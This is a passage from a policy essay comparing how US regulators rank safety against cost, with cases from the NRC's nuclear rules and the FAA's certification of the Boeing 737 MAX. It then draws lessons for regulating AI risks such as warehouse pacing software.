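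Suppose an upgrade costs $10 million and the NRC values the expected safety gain at $4 million. The NRC must order the upgrade if the plant falls short of adequate protection without it, but cannot if the plant already meets that level. The decision depends on what the NRC counts as adequate protection, which it has never defined as a single number.

After the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide which new safety measures were necessary for adequate protection and which were extras. In 2012 it ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators for long power cuts, which it considered necessary for adequate protection. Its staff also proposed filters for the vents of about thirty older reactors, to catch radioactive material in an accident. The commissioners treated the filters as an extra and dropped the idea in 2015, after the analysis found too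 little measurable benefit. Both decisions are defensible, and it is clear which test the NRC applied to which equipment.

Cost has influenced at least one decision that the safety minimum was supposed to settle. In 2001, NRC staff suspected that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracks, and considered ordering that plant to shut down early. Instead, they let it run for about six more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had let the plant keep running largely to spare its owner the financial impact of an early shutdown.

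No US reactor has had a serious accident since Three Mile Island in 1979. This record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the law's safety floor works, because serious accidents are rare everywhere. If, for illustration, each of 94 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 83%. If the risk doubled, the chance would still be about 69%. The floor was also already in the law in 1979, and it did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

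The nuclear safety floor is now in question. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Like the UK's growth objective for financial regulators, this added a goal without removing the safety duty. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. A month later he dismissed one of its commissioners.

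None of this changed the words "adequate protection". But if the NRC decided that small doses are harmless, the same words would allow larger doses. As with protective equipment in the chemical cases, a government can change the outcome by changing the assumption officials use to measure safety.

### Aviation: safety first on paper

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, and from 1958 it also had a duty to promote civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the FAA's double role. That October Congress removed the duty to promote and made safety the highest priority. The negotiators who wrote the final text said they wanted only to address the public perception of a conflict, not to change how the FAA worked. The FAA still had to encourage the development of aviation, and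 in 2009 Biber listed it among the agencies with conflicting goals.

In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had designed it quickly to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and promised airlines that their 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Many pilots did not know MCAS existed. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

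The priority in the law did not prevent this, for several reasons.

Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate more certification work, and Boeing employees did much of it on the agency's behalf. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5. A priority rule works only if somebody notices the conflict, and FAA engineers who relied on the lower figure had no reason to think that safety and Boeing's schedule were in conflict.

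Managers could see whether a certification was late, but not how likely a sensor was to fail. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this kind of difference shifts effort toward the goal that is easier to measure. Deleting a word from the FAA's mandate did not change what its managers could measure.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A strict safety-first ranking would have required the FAA to ground the aircraft at once. Instead, the FAA applied the numerical levels of acceptable risk in its own written guidelines, although the law that put safety first contains no such numbers.

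Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that focused on who checks what. Among other things, the FAA must now approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and review critical design features before delegating checks on them. This seems a better remedy than restating that safety comes first.

Still, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Flying also became much safer in other rich countries, which did not make Congress's 1996 change, so the improvement more likely came from better aircraft, training and sharing of incident reports.

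### The cases against the three tests

| Law | Order of goals | Consistency | Stability | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | EPA weighed risk against cost | Hard to judge, with four exposure rules by 1992 | High, because EPA had largely stopped trying | Asbestos use fell by more than 99%, mostly for other reasons |
| Chemicals since 2016 | Cost barred from the risk finding | Low: courts found one rule too strict and another too weak | Mixed: the asbestos ban survived, but the methylene chloride rule did not | Too early to measure |
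| Air quality limits | Health only, with cost considered by states | Fairly high, though the choice of number is hard to explain | High: the 2024 soot limit survived a hostile government | Large falls in pollution, only partly due to the limits |
| Nuclear power | A floor without cost, then a cost test | Fairly high, with Davis-Besse as an exception | High until 2024, now uncertain | No serious accident since 1979, but such accidents are rare |
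| Aviation since 1996 | Safety as the highest priority | Low for the 737 MAX | The text lasted, but practice depended on delegation | Excellent, apart from 346 deaths on the MAX |

The rankings did best on stability, especially where the law also required a public number. The table gives very little evidence that ranking goals improves safety, because each improvement has at least one other good explanation.

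The timing of these laws also makes the comparison harder. Lawmakers tend to rank goals after a disaster, as Congress did after the ValuJet crash, and the years after a disaster often look better by chance. If an industry has a 10% risk of a major accident every year, whatever the law requires, 59% of five-year periods will have no accident. More than half of reforms would then seem to have worked, even if none had any effect.

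Ranking goals can also look less effective than it is, because Congress is more likely to put safety first for unusually frightening or dangerous hazards, which may be harder to regulate. Carrigan faced a similar problem when he compared regulators with mixed missions to others, since Congress does not assign missions at random. Only the chemical law had both kinds of mandate for the same hazards, and Congress changed too much else at the same time to isolate the effect of the ranking.

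### From chemicals and aircraft to AI

These cases apply better to some AI risks than to others. The risk from software that sets the pace for warehouse packers resembles air pollution, because inspectors can count injuries, compare warehouses and set a limit that anybody can check. Hiring software fits them less well, because no instrument measures how much unequal treatment is too much. Catastrophic risks from advanced models are most like nuclear accidents, because a regulator would have to rely on tests and assumptions instead of accident figures. But the NRC has had decades to study a few reactor designs, while developers release new models every few months.

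US workplace law already ranks its goals in a way that should help packers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that this wording rules out a cost-benefit test. In November 2000 OSHA issued a rule on injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Congress repealed it four months later, using a procedure that bars an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without a new law. Packers still have no federal limit on their pace, although the statute gives workers' health priority over other goals.

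In 2016, Democrats agreed to let federal decisions under the chemical law override many state rules in exchange for removing cost from the risk finding. States had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards by then. When EPA later narrowed its risk findings, people in some states risked losing state protection without gaining any from the federal government. Current proposals for a US law on AI would also override some state laws. A state that gave up its own rules in exchange for a federal promise to put safety first would depend on how federal officials measure safety.

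Rothschild would instead have preferred to make companies show that a chemical's economic benefits outweigh its harm. In the warehouse example, the vendor would have to show the same for its pacing software before selling it. An agency would then have less incentive to overlook evidence, because missing evidence would count against the vendor.

### The best argument for each kind of law

The soot case is the best argument for ranking. The new government disliked the limit and asked a court to remove it, arguing that EPA had ignored cost, but it lost. Under a law that left its goals open, the same government could have decided that cost deserved more weight and explained why. A ranking cannot stop officials from manipulating the evidence, but it limits the reasons they can give, and outside scientists can check those reasons. Biber adds that one goal tends to dominate in any agency. If so,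 leaving the goals unranked does not produce balance, and it makes sense for elected legislators to choose the dominant goal.

The best argument for open mandates is that an agency with a top goal may neglect its other goals. In *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, the legal scholar Lee warns that an agency that concentrates on a narrow mission pays selective attention to its other duties, and that the resulting gaps can end in a crisis. An AI regulator told to put catastrophic risk first might do that job well but never look at packing speeds. Priorities also become outdated. EPA spent years on a ban that prevents about $6,000 worth of measured cancers a year, while many chemicals in everyday use had never been tested for safety. An agency free to compare risks and costs across all chemicals might have started with a different one.

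Lee's argument is weaker against laws that set a minimum level of safety than against laws that put one goal above all others. The NRC must secure adequate protection, but it can weigh costs and benefits above that level. A labour inspectorate could work in the same way, enforcing a fixed limit on injury rates and balancing its goals once that limit is met. It would still need its own injury data. The FAA had a clear priority in 2017, but it relied on Boeing's figures.
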